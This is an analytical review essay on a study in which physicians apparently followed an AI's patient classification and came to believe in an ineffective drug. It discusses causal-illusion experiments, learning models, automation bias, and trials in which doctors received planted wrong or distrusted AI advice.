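Adding a first measurement could affect the results, because asking people what they believe can change how they learn. In Lee and colleagues' other experiment, about a chemical and the growth of cells, participants who stated their beliefs beforehand ended up with no detectable illusion, while those asked only at the end had a clear one. In the drug experiment, asking beforehand made no significant difference. Lee and colleagues do not know why the results differed, and they call their conclusion about this protective effect tentative.

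The physicians may not have learned as much as these participants did, because Lee and colleagues made the task easy by having half of the patients treated and half recover. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro, 2019) used conditions much closer to those of the high-label patients in Experiment 2. In that study, 150 psychology students saw records of patients, three quarters of whom had taken a useless drug. Three quarters of those who took it recovered, as did three quarters of those who didn't. Half of the students rated the drug after 48 patients and the other half after 288.

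The Rescorla–Wagner model, a well-known theory of learning, predicts that the longer session would help. People strengthen or weaken the link between drug and recovery a little each time an outcome surprises them. The link grows too strong at first, when the drug and recovery keep occurring together, then slowly fades towards its true value of zero. But the students who had seen six times as many patients gave about the same ratings as the others, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference. If that holds for physicians, a longer session would not have corrected their belief in the useless drug.

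Asking for ratings more often did help. The students who first rated the drug after 48 patients went on to see 288, rating it again after every 48 more, and their illusion weakened. Barberia and colleagues had suspected that it might, because earlier research on stereotypes had found that a similar illusion faded when people gave ratings every few trials and persisted when they gave them only at the end. The physicians gave ratings only at the end, so their illusion may have been stronger than it would have been if someone had occasionally made them stop and think about the drug.

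Being unable to tell whether a drug works is also different from being too ready to say that it does. *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* (2024) discusses experiments that separate the two. In one, participants judged whether a chemical caused a strain of bacteria to survive. When survival was more common, they were more likely to say the chemical caused it, but they were no worse at distinguishing a chemical that had an effect from one that had none.

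The physicians rated the useless drug almost as highly as the effective one, but these ratings are hard to compare because more patients recovered in Experiment 2, which tested the useless drug. The average physician saw about 42 of 60 patients recover there, compared with about 34 of 60 in Experiment 1. If frequent recovery makes people readier to credit a drug, it would have raised the ratings in Experiment 2 and could have hidden some ability to tell the two drugs apart. The physicians' treatment decisions suggest that they had some of this ability, since they gave the useless drug less often under both labels. The paper's abstract says that physicians "struggled to learn", which fits this evidence better than the statement that they did not use the information.

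### Bias or reasonable deference

Vinas and colleagues raise another objection themselves. The physicians could not draw on the knowledge they would normally use to question a classification, and they did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. The researchers write that following the label may therefore have been a sensible way to deal with ignorance, and that their results "cannot completely distinguish" such behaviour from a cognitive bias.

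They also suppose that the physicians probably assumed the AI was validated and error-free, as doctors often do when a hospital introduces a new system. They think physicians would have paid more attention to the recoveries if the instructions had called the AI experimental. This would be easy to test, since Yarritu and Matute changed people's expectations of a drug by altering one sentence in the instructions.

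If the researchers are right about this, their criticism of the physicians in Experiment 1 is weaker. Someone who starts out 99% sure of a label that claims a 20-point difference should still be 96% sure after seeing what the average physician saw. If the label claims a 40-point difference, they should still be about 25% sure.

But the physicians probably weren't justified in being so confident. The same instructions told them that the drug was still in development and its effectiveness unproven. Spratt and colleagues used a finished randomized trial to check the prostate cancer label, and it's hard to see how anyone could have done the same for a drug not yet shown to work. The AI might have relied on laboratory findings or experience with similar drugs, but that would justify much less than 99%. A physician who thought about the instructions had some reason to treat the label as a hypothesis.

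Vinas and colleagues reply to the objection by distinguishing the physicians' actions from their beliefs. They argue that even if it was sensible to follow the label when giving the drug, the physicians should have realized from the recovery rates that something was wrong, and their judgments of the drug should at least have reflected the evidence. This is a good reply for Experiment 2, where the evidence against the drug having a strong effect was overwhelming, but it goes too far for Experiment 1. A judgment can reflect both the evidence and the label, and how much weight each deserves depends on how much reason the physicians had to trust the AI and how large a difference they thought the label meant.

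In Experiment 1, the physicians' treatment decisions are harder to defend as deference than their beliefs are. If the label was right and meant that 50% of low-label patients would recover with the drug instead of 70%, the drug was still worth giving to all of them, because only 20% recovered without it and the task mentioned no side effects. Yet the average physician withheld it from 13 of 30. Withholding makes more sense if the physicians thought the drug hardly worked for these patients, but then seeing about 12 of the 17 they treated recover should have changed their minds. It is therefore difficult to find one reading of the label that justifies both their beliefs and their decisions to withhold the drug.

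Habit may explain some of this. Real drugs have side effects, and doctors are rightly reluctant to give an unproven one to a patient who is unlikely to benefit much. A physician could have brought this caution into the experiment without noticing that nothing in the task called for it. Leaving an occasional patient untreated was also useful because it showed how people did without the drug, but a physician who wanted to learn this had no reason to choose mostly low-label patients.

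In Experiment 1, physicians who said they considered the AI unreliable followed the label about as much as the others did, which is some evidence against deliberate deference. It isn't conclusive, because they were asked only after they had treated everyone, and some may have changed their minds about the AI by then.

The laypeople in the 2025 study made the same mistake, so doctors' training in following protocols isn't needed to explain the pattern either. Vinas and colleagues suggest that those who had a generous budget and an effective drug, and who treated both groups alike, had probably learned from experience that the drug worked about equally well for everyone, but then relied on the label when asked for a judgment.

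## Why an ineffective treatment can look effective

In Experiment 2, the physicians came to believe that an ineffective drug worked. This is a causal illusion, the belief that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. People can form one without an AI label or any hope that a treatment works. In *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023) told people about a machine that sometimes gave a fictional Mr X an electric shock and had a light that sometimes came on. Shocks were equally common with the light on and off, and the instructions did not suggest how the two might be connected. On average, people still concluded that the light caused the shocks.

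### Frequent recovery and frequent treatment

The illusion is stronger when the outcome is common. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* (Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey, 2019) describes a classic experiment in which the psychologists Alloy and Abramson asked people how much control pressing a button gave them over a green light. When the button had no effect, people thought they had more control if the light came on often than if it came on rarely. Similarly, when an illness usually passes on its own, recovery is common whether or not the treatment works. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco, Yarritu and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of back pain, which often goes away without treatment and for which many Americans prefer alternative medicine.

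Patients can improve by different amounts, so Chow and colleagues gave 56 people a version of the task in which each of 100 fictional patients improved by between 1 and 99 points. Half of the patients took a drug that had no effect on recovery. One group of participants saw mostly good recoveries, averaging 68, and the other saw mostly poor ones, averaging 32. On a scale from −100 (the drug makes recovery worse) to +100 (it improves recovery), the first group rated the drug at 33.6 on average and the second at 16.5.

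Frequent success can even make a harmful method look useful. In an experiment from *Causal illusions in the classroom*, a fictional teaching method lowered students' results. Participants noticed this, predicting an average score of 44 with the method and 59 with ordinary teaching. Yet those who had seen mostly high scores rated the method as slightly effective. That rating was only just significantly above zero, so the finding needs replicating. But it suggests that people can know a method is worse than the alternative and still credit it with good results.

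The other condition that strengthens the illusion is frequent treatment. *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* (Blanco, Barberia and Matute, 2014) reports that people who are free to choose usually treat more than half of the patients. In earlier experiments, getting people to treat more often had strengthened the illusion, and getting them to treat less often had weakened it. The 2014 study compared a drug with side effects to one without. People gave the drug without side effects more often, and those who gave a drug more often tended to think it worked better. The physicians' task did not mention side effects.

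Blanco, Matute and Vadillo found in 2013 that the illusion is strongest when treatment and recovery are both common, perhaps because more patients then both take the treatment and recover. If 80% of patients take a useless drug and 80% recover anyway, 64% of all patients take the drug and recover. If both figures are 50%, only 25% do. For the same reason, the average physician in Experiment 2 saw about twice as many such cases among the high-label patients as among the low-label ones.

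### Why untreated patients count for so little

Recoveries among patients who took a drug don't show that it works unless they are compared with what happens to untreated patients. But Yarritu and Matute report that people usually give the most weight to treated patients who recovered, then to treated patients who stayed ill, then to untreated patients who recovered, and the least to untreated patients who stayed ill.

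One reason may be that people see too few untreated cases to learn from them. In the first experiment by Ng and colleagues, a light was on in three quarters of the trials, and a shock followed in 75% of trials whether it was on or off. Afterwards, people estimated how many shocks would follow in 100 trials of each kind. Their estimates were nearly right for trials with the light on (71.5) but far too low for trials with it off (44.8). Similarly, the physicians in Experiment 2 gave the drug to 23 high-label patients on average and withheld it from 7. If they underestimated recovery without the drug to a similar extent, they would have thought the drug helped.

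But seeing more untreated cases doesn't solve the problem completely. In Ng and colleagues' second experiment, the light was on in half of the trials, and shocks followed half of the time whether it was on or off. People's estimates of how often shocks followed were now close to correct, at 53 with the light on and 47 with it off. Those who rated the light's effect on a scale from −100 to +100 still gave it 17 on average, when the correct rating was 0, although their own estimates for the two kinds of trial differed by about 4 points.

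People may also explain recovery after treatment differently from recovery without it. Lovibond, Chow and Lee (2023), in *How do Participants Interpret Trials from Individual Cells*, showed laypeople 64 patients, three quarters of whom took a useless drug, and asked why some had recovered. Of the 148 participants, 85 attributed recovery after treatment to the medicine alone. For recovery without treatment, they mostly suggested strong immunity, mild illness or spontaneous recovery. Many did not consider that these causes could have helped the treated patients too.

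In a second experiment, Lovibond and colleagues asked participants whether the same causes were at work in treated and untreated patients. Participants who attributed recovery after treatment mostly to the medicine had given it an average rating of about 46 on a scale from −100 to +100. Those who attributed recovery mostly to whatever had cured the untreated patients had given the medicine an average rating of about 4. Participants gave their ratings first, so some may have chosen an explanation that fitted their rating.

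Lovibond and colleagues point out that this reasoning could be defensible, because comparing recovery rates is unfair to the drug if the untreated patients who recover really do have stronger immune systems. But this defence doesn't work well for the physicians. They chose whom to leave untreated and knew only each patient's label, so they couldn't have picked out those with strong immune systems.

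Another possible defence is that some cases are more informative than others. When recovery is rare, it is surprising for a treated patient to get well, and the drug could explain it, whereas an untreated patient is expected to stay ill. *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion* found results compatible with this kind of reasoning. It could excuse a physician who had just started Experiment 2, but not one who had already seen most untreated patients recover.

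### Two theories of the illusion

Researchers have proposed two main kinds of theory to explain how these errors arise. One starts from the formula for contingency and gives each kind of case its own weight. With the letters introduced earlier for the four cells, a common version is

weighted ΔP = wₐa/(wₐa + w_b b) − w_c c/(w_c c + w_d d)

If all four weights are equal, this is the ordinary contingency. Suppose instead a physician in Experiment 2 counts each treated patient who recovers as two patients and everyone else as one. For every 100 treated patients, the 70 recoveries count as 140, so the recovery rate seems to be 140/170, or about 82%. The rate for untreated patients is still 70%, so a useless drug appears to raise the recovery rate by 12 percentage points.

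This version can't explain why the physicians rated the drug differently for the two labels. The number of treated patients cancels out of the first fraction, so the physician would get 12 points for both groups, however many patients they treated in each. A rule that adds up weighted cases instead of comparing rates explains the difference better. If treated recoveries again count twice, the average physician's patients in Experiment 2, as reconstructed earlier, give weighted totals of about 34 for the drug and 12 against it in the high-label group, and 21 for and 17 against in the low-label group. A physician who counted this way would believe the drug worked for both groups, but more strongly for the high-label one.

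The double weight is only an illustration, and it is easy to find weights that fit a known result. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues criticize weighted rules in general for this reason. With four adjustable weights, such a rule could predict one result as easily as its opposite.

The other kind of theory describes how people learn from one patient at a time. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, each patient changes the strength V of the link between a possible cause and recovery:

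new V = old V + αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not, ΣV is the combined strength of all possible causes present, and αβ sets the speed of learning. The term in brackets measures how surprising the outcome is. The model also includes a background cause, present for every patient, that stands for everything besides the drug that might lead to recovery.

Suppose the learning speed is 0.2 and both links start at zero. The first patient takes the drug and recovers, so the drug's link and the background's link each gain 0.2. The second patient does the same, but this recovery is less surprising, so each link gains only 0.12. The third recovers without the drug, so only the background's link grows, to about 0.46, while the drug's stays at 0.32. As more untreated patients recover, the background gets more of the credit and the drug's link falls towards zero. If every patient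 took the drug, the drug and the background would keep getting equal credit.

The illusion often doesn't fade, which is a problem for this theory. Barberia and colleagues found about the same ratings after 288 patients as after 48, and a 2021 study by Moreno-Fernández's group also found no effect of the length of training. The model can fit these results if people are assumed to learn more from treated patients than from untreated ones. But Moreno-Fernández and colleagues note that this makes it almost the same explanation as the weighted rule, and they don't think either theory is clearly better.

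### How a label feeds the illusion

If people believe that a drug works better for some patients, they will give it to those patients more often. They then see more of those patients take the drug and recover, which seems to confirm their belief.

Yarritu and Matute's experiments show how strong this effect can be. They led some people to expect a useless drug to work, and these people gave it to 74% of 100 patients and rated it at 65. People led to expect recovery without the drug gave it to 45% and rated it at 45. When the researchers decided who got the drug, people rated it higher if 80% of patients received it than if 50% did.

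Vinas and colleagues applied the same idea to patient labels in their 2025 study, which did not mention AI. Their first experiment, with 99 participants from Prolific, used an effective drug. Patients recovered 70% of the time with it and 20% of the time without it. The researchers told 47 participants that money for the drug was tight and 52 that it was plentiful, and a bar on the screen showed how much was left. Each dose used one sixtieth of the tight budget or one six-hundredth of the ample one, so even the tight budget was enough to treat all 60 patients.

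Participants with tight and ample budgets gave the drug to high-label patients about equally often and rated it about equally effective for them. Those with the tight budget saved money by giving it to fewer low-label patients, and they also rated it less effective for those patients. A mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable accounts for the effect of another, suggested that the treatment rate explained this difference in ratings. The budget had no significant effect on the ratings once the researchers took the treatment rate into account. The published coefficients for this analysis don't add up as they should, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

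In the second experiment, 170 psychology students worked with a useless drug: 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The labels also changed from "highly" and "barely" sensitive to "sensitive" and "non-sensitive". Again, students on the tight budget gave the drug less often to patients with the lower label and rated it lower for them. This time the coefficients add up. The total effect of the budget on those ratings was 0.333, of which 0.207 went through the treatment rate and 0.126 did not. Vinas and colleagues call this total mediation because the remaining 0.126 was not statistically significant (p = .07). But that is more than a third of the total, so it would be safer to say that the treatment rate explained most of the effect.

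In the second experiment, the tight budget brought people's ratings for low-label patients closer to the correct rating of zero. An earlier study by the same group, without labels, had found that a tight budget weakened belief in a useless drug. With labels, the budget did not have this effect for high-label patients, whom people treated as if money were no problem. When the drug worked, the same thrift meant withholding it from patients who would have benefited.

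The hardest result to explain is that laypeople with an ample budget in the first experiment treated both groups at similar rates but still rated the drug higher for the high-label patients. By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, this gap in ratings was about 0.7 standard deviations, the same as for the physicians in Experiment 1. But the physicians, who had no budget, treated the two groups much more unevenly (a gap of 0.9 standard deviations, against about 0.3 for the laypeople). The studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a label can produce a ratings gap of this size with little contribution from uneven treatment.

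### Seeking evidence and weighing it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes, or to give such evidence more weight. A physician who gives the drug mainly to high-label patients collects evidence where they expect the drug to succeed. Vinas and colleagues use the term in this sense when they list possible reasons for following a wrong label. This behaviour can contribute to a causal illusion even if the physician then weighs every case equally.

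A physician might also make the mistake of biased weighing, by crediting the drug when a treated high-label patient recovers but attributing a treated low-label patient's recovery to luck. This could produce different ratings even if the physician treated both groups equally.

There is some evidence that expectations affect how people judge data when they care about the answer. In *Causal Illusions in the Service of Political Attitudes*, Moreno-Fernández and colleagues showed participants information about a political party's measures and the state of the economy, which were unrelated. They reported that people on the left saw more of a connection when the party was left-wing, and people on the right when it was right-wing, even though the data were identical. Yarritu and Matute found no such effect when people couldn't choose whom to treat, but their participants had no personal stake in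 an invented drug. The physicians had no stake in the treatment they judged either, although they may have had more trust in a medical classification.

An experiment could separate these explanations if the researchers chose who got the drug and treated the same share of patients under each label. If physicians then rated the drug the same under both labels, uneven treatment must have caused the original gap. If the gap remained, physicians were either weighing the cases unequally or relying on the label.

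It would also help to ask physicians how many treated patients in each group recovered, as Ng and colleagues did for shocks. Physicians who remembered too few recoveries among treated low-label patients would have a distorted view of the evidence. Physicians who remembered a 70% recovery rate in both groups but still gave different ratings would have explained some recoveries away or trusted the AI over what they saw.

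Every patient in the physicians' task either recovered or did not, so there was little room to interpret individual outcomes in a biased way. Real outcomes are often less clear. Chow and colleagues suggest that people might count a middling improvement as a success if the patient took the drug and as a failure if the patient did not, though they did not test this.

### What the physicians' ratings measured

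The physicians' ratings for high-label patients, 69.5 and 67.6, were close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients. The researchers had asked how effective the drug was, but many physicians may have answered the easier question of how often treated patients recover.

This would explain why the ratings barely differed between the two experiments. It also fits the teaching experiment, where people credited a method that went with good results even though ordinary teaching went with better ones.

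It can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians rated the drug much lower for the low-label patients, who recovered just as often when treated. Perhaps they lowered their answers to fit the label, especially if they had treated few of these patients and had little other evidence. In other experiments, average ratings have also been well below the recovery rate. Yarritu and Matute's participants saw 80% of patients recover and gave average ratings of 65 and 45. So the match with 70 may be partly a coincidence. Repeating Experiment 2 with a recovery rate of 90%, both with and without the drug, would show whether the ratings rise to about 90.

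The rating scale, which stopped at 0, may also have made the illusion look bigger than it was. The physicians could not say that the drug was harmful, and the correct answer in Experiment 2 was at the very end of the scale, where people are often reluctant to answer. Ng and colleagues compared this kind of scale with one running from −100 to +100:

| Share of trials with the light on, and with a shock | Average rating, 0 to 100 scale | Average rating, −100 to +100 scale |
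|---|---|---|
| 75% | 56.8 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 43.0 | 17.0 |

The one-way scale added between 17 and 26 points, but the illusion also appeared on a two-way scale. Using that scale and a medical story much like the physicians', Lovibond and colleagues found average ratings of 24 and 30 for a useless drug in the two groups of their first experiment. If the one-way scale raised the physicians' ratings by as much as 26 points, their rating for high-label patients in Experiment 2 would still have been about 42 without it. This correction is crude because the physicians had a different task. The scale also does not explain why they rated the drug higher for one group of patients than for the other, since they used the same scale for both labels.

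For Experiment 1, there is also a case for a different correct answer. Vinas and colleagues used the contingency, which is 70 − 20 = 50. The psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed another measure in 1997, called causal power, which estimates how often a cause produces an effect that would not have happened anyway:

causal power = ΔP/(1 − recovery rate without the drug)

Of every 100 patients in Experiment 1, 20 would have recovered without treatment, so the drug could help only the other 80. It cured 50 of them, or 62.5%. This assumes that the drug never prevents a recovery and that it works independently of whatever else makes patients better.

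By this standard, the physicians overrated the drug by 7 points for high-label patients, instead of 19.5. Their rating for low-label patients, which had looked almost exactly right, was 11.5 points too low. The label would then have made physicians underrate a good drug for one group more than it made them overrate it for the other.

A drug that does not raise the recovery rate has a causal power of zero, so causal power does not justify the ratings in Experiment 2. To justify a rating of 67.6 by Cheng's formula, a physician who saw 70% of treated patients recover would have to believe that only about 7% recover without the drug.

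## Automation bias, and whether it mattered that the label came from an AI

People credit useless treatments whether or not an AI is involved. But Vinas and colleagues list automation bias first among the reasons people might follow a wrong classification, and describe it as believing the AI by default, without question. Researchers usually define the term more narrowly, and it is unclear whether the physicians showed automation bias in that narrower sense.

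### What counts as automation bias

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s in research on aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring that pilots used to do. They used it to mean the habit of using an automated cue instead of looking for information and weighing it. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment with a simulated flight task. Some participants had only their instruments, which were always right. Others also had a computer that watched the instruments and recommended actions, and was right most of the time. The participants without the computer did better at monitoring.

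Those with the computer made errors of omission, missing events because the computer had not flagged them, and errors of commission, following its recommendations although the instruments contradicted them.

Both terms have since been adopted in medicine. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, define automation bias as "naively over-relying on computer information", which happens when people trust the machine more than their own conclusions. A radiographer commits an error of commission by reporting a fracture only because the software marked one, and an error of omission by missing a fracture because the software didn't mark it.

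A doctor shows automation bias when they have better information within reach but do not use it because of the machine's output. A wrong answer after wrong advice does not prove this, because complacency, anchoring and justified trust can all lead to the same answer.

Complacency means failing to monitor a system that seems to be working. For example, a radiologist might miss a small cancer that the software left unmarked. This is complacency if the radiologist barely looked at that part of the image because the software had been right all week. It is automation bias in weighing the evidence if the radiologist found the spot suspicious but dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The written report would be the same in both cases, and many researchers treat the two ideas as overlapping. The July 2026 study has the same ambiguity, since a physician could have clicked past the recovery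 data without reading it, or read it and trusted the AI more.

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the information that comes first, whatever its source. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a case from a trial in Pakistan. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. A doctor who settled on ALS may have deferred to the AI. But if a colleague's note of "ALS?" at the top of the chart would have misled the doctor just as much, the mistake was anchoring, and it didn't matter that the suggestion came from an AI.

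Justified trust is the hardest to tell apart from automation bias, because it also produces errors. Suppose software reads 95 of 100 scans correctly and a doctor working alone reads 80 correctly. If the doctor always defers to the software, they make 5 mistakes instead of 20. An experimenter who showed this doctor only the 5 scans the software got wrong would conclude that the doctor had a severe automation bias. The trust is justified if the doctor has good grounds for it and would give it up if the software started to fail. The physicians in the July 2026 study had weaker grounds, since nobody had told them that the AI was validated.

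Under the narrow definition of automation bias, the gap between the physicians' ratings for high-label and low-label patients could be an error of commission, because the recoveries on the screen contradicted the label. Their belief that the useless drug worked fits less well, because the AI's task was to sort patients, and people form the same belief without any machine advice about the drug.

### Doctors given wrong advice

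In the best-known medical study of automation bias, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI suggested a grade for each image. Its first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

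In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim et al., 2025), nine radiologists checked the same twenty brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. These false alarms made the radiologists more suspicious that an aneurysm was present, and the inexperienced ones recommended more intensive follow-up. The sample was very small, but because each radiologist also read the scans without AI, the researchers could separate the AI's influence from the difficulty of the images.

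A larger American study also measured clinicians' accuracy without help. Bihorac reports that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 clinicians in 13 states. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points from that baseline when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI.

The trial with the ALS case tested whether training in AI protects doctors from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues report on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course, which covered how to evaluate an AI's output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o and the usual reference works. For 22 of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three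 of the six suggestions. In the ALS case, the suggestion cited a test of the woman's muscles that was not in the case description.

Three physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given sound suggestions averaged 84.9%, and the group whose suggestions included planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound suggestions and 76.1% in the other group.

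These averages combine cases with good and bad advice. If the physicians in the second group did as well as the others on their three cases without planted errors, they chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with them. So the errors lowered their accuracy considerably, but they still got most of those cases right. Some may never have opened the wrong suggestion, since they were free to ignore the AI.

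Everyone in the trial had access to the AI and had taken the course. The trial therefore shows that wrong suggestions are worse than right ones, but not whether they are worse than no suggestions or whether the course helped. Sánchez (2026) is similarly cautious in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. The evidence on harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or from designs with clear limits, and in Sánchez's view it does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

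Some clinicians lose trust in a poor system as they use it. Rainey and colleagues tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones with an AI that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 X-ray examinations in the study. Calling every examination normal would have been just as accurate, because 12 showed nothing wrong. Each participant judged three examinations, first alone and then after seeing the AI's output. Seeing the output improved accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong or when students judged abnormal examinations. The participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, although nobody told them the right answers.

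*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes another experiment, in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. The same kind of explanation raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong.

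### Why the physicians' task was different

Every case in these experiments had a right answer, and the doctor could check the advice against the case itself. A doctor could recognize the woman's antibodies as a reason to doubt the ALS suggestion without having seen any other patient.

In the July 2026 study, physicians could detect the label's error only by adding up results from many patients and comparing the groups, because no single patient could disprove the label. A treated high-label patient who stayed ill was consistent with it, since nobody had said that the drug always works for such patients. A treated low-label patient who recovered was only weak evidence against it.

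Medical knowledge helps doctors check a case. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions better than the least experienced, although they still did badly. Such knowledge helps much less with the physicians' task, since nobody has any experience of Lyndsay syndrome. The physicians needed a good memory for counts and the habit of comparing treated with untreated patients, and a doctor who would have spotted the myasthenia at once may have neither.

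Sánchez makes a similar distinction. Clinicians can recognize an explicit contradiction at the bedside, but routine use of one hospital model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did not reveal that its risk estimates had become unreliable across patients as a group. So the experiments with wrong diagnoses support the July 2026 result less than they seem to. They show that doctors sometimes accept advice that the case in front of them contradicts, but not how well doctors notice an error that becomes apparent only across sixty patients.

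The difference may also explain why the physicians didn't turn against the AI. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) summarizes a finding by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms human judgment. The physicians may never have seen the AI appear to fail, because the individual results of all sixty patients were compatible with the label.

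### Doctors who trust AI too little

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use algorithms. The opposite is algorithm appreciation, which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes as following identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. People show both, depending on the situation, but aversion is often stronger among experts in the field concerned. If physicians are like other experts, the words "classified by an AI" should make them more sceptical.

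A 2024 trial suggests that doctors can do much worse when they distrust AI advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how 50 physicians, half of whom had access to the language model GPT-4, worked on up to six written cases in an hour. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, so physicians would have done better by submitting its answers than by combining its advice with their own judgment.

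This shows the danger of doctors relying on an AI too little, the opposite of the danger in Pakistan. An experimenter who plants errors can only find doctors relying on an AI too much, because ignoring it is always the right response to those errors. The physicians here didn't necessarily distrust the AI. They may have asked it narrow questions, or stopped consulting it once they had an idea of their own.

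*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), the most careful measurement of distrust, surveyed 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. Each physician read six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. These infections usually call for antibiotics, but laboratory confirmation takes days, so doctors have to decide without it. The physicians estimated the probability of infection and said whether they would prescribe. They then received a positive or negative result and answered again.

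The researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive the result from either a urine dipstick, a test they use all the time, or a fictitious AI tool, which they were asked to assume was clinically approved. Both had the same stated accuracy, detecting 80% of infections and correctly giving a negative result for 60% of patients without one.

The dipstick result changed the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average. The change with the AI result was 7.6 points, or 41%, smaller. Much of this difference came from physicians who hardly responded to the AI. Huang and colleagues counted physicians as non-adopters if their estimates moved by less than three points for at least four of the six patients. Of the physicians with the AI tool, 34.1% were non-adopters, compared with 6.7% of those with the dipstick.

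The stated accuracy makes it possible to work out how far the estimates should have moved. A positive result is 0.8/0.4 = 2 times as likely in a patient with an infection as in one without, and a negative result is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 times as likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of infection by these numbers. Huang and colleagues estimated how strongly the physicians responded as a power of the same numbers, where a power of 1 is exactly right and anything smaller is too weak. For the dipstick, the powers were 1.07 after a positive result and 1.12 after a negative one. For the AI, they were 0.87 and 0.55. A physician who at first considered infection as likely as not would, at these average rates, end up here:

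| Result | Correct by Bayes' rule | Response to the dipstick | Response to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The physicians used positive AI results almost correctly but gave negative ones too little weight. As a result, physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to drop the plan after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick result.

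Huang and colleagues think medical training explains the contrast. Doctors learn that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, but they have no such rule for a new AI tool, even when they know its accuracy. When asked what they had considered, non-adopters tended to express general scepticism or complain that they could not see how the tool worked. One wrote, "I don't trust AI yet". Adopters more often mentioned the tool's accuracy or the additional data behind it.

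The physicians may have had a good reason to discount the AI. The tool drew on the patient's earlier diagnoses and prescriptions, some of which the case description had already mentioned. A physician who had considered those in the first estimate should not count them again in full, so equal accuracy doesn't quite call for an equal response.

But another part of the study makes it unlikely that many physicians reasoned this way. For three further patients, they saw an AI result and a dipstick result together, and the two always agreed. The researchers told some physicians that the AI had already used the dipstick result and others that it had not. The first group had less new information, so by Bayes' rule their estimates should have moved 7.3 points less on average. But both groups moved by about the same amount, which means that physicians who had underused the AI on its own now counted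 some of the same evidence twice.

The results from the Danish physicians and those in the July 2026 study may not contradict each other. The Danes were dealing with a disease they treat regularly, and they had to give their own estimate before seeing the AI result. The other physicians saw the label first and had little to weigh against it, since every patient had the same unknown disease. This explanation would also fit the Columbia experiment, where physicians could use what they knew to resist wrong advice. But no study has tested it by giving physicians the same AI with a familiar disease and an invented one.

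### The same advice from another source

The Danish experiment compared a new AI with a familiar test, so it can't separate distrust of AI from distrust of anything new. A new laboratory test with the same stated accuracy might have met with the same reluctance. To measure the effect of the "AI" label, researchers need to keep the advice the same and change only its stated source.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report, describes a randomized study of internal medicine faculty. These doctors rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed the advice came from.

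That is the closest available comparison for the July 2026 study, and it suggests that a wrong classification by a panel of specialists would have misled the physicians about as much as the AI's did. This is only tentative, because accepting a specialist's advice is different from holding on to a classification while the patients' recoveries contradict it. Doctors could trust both sources equally at first and still be slower to abandon one of them.

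Studies of other readers mostly find that an AI label lowers trust a little. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports an experiment in which texts by health professionals and by a language model carried true or false source labels. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 4.04 under a human label and 3.82 under an AI label, regardless of who had written the text. The language model's texts scored slightly higher than the professionals' (3.97 against 3.89).

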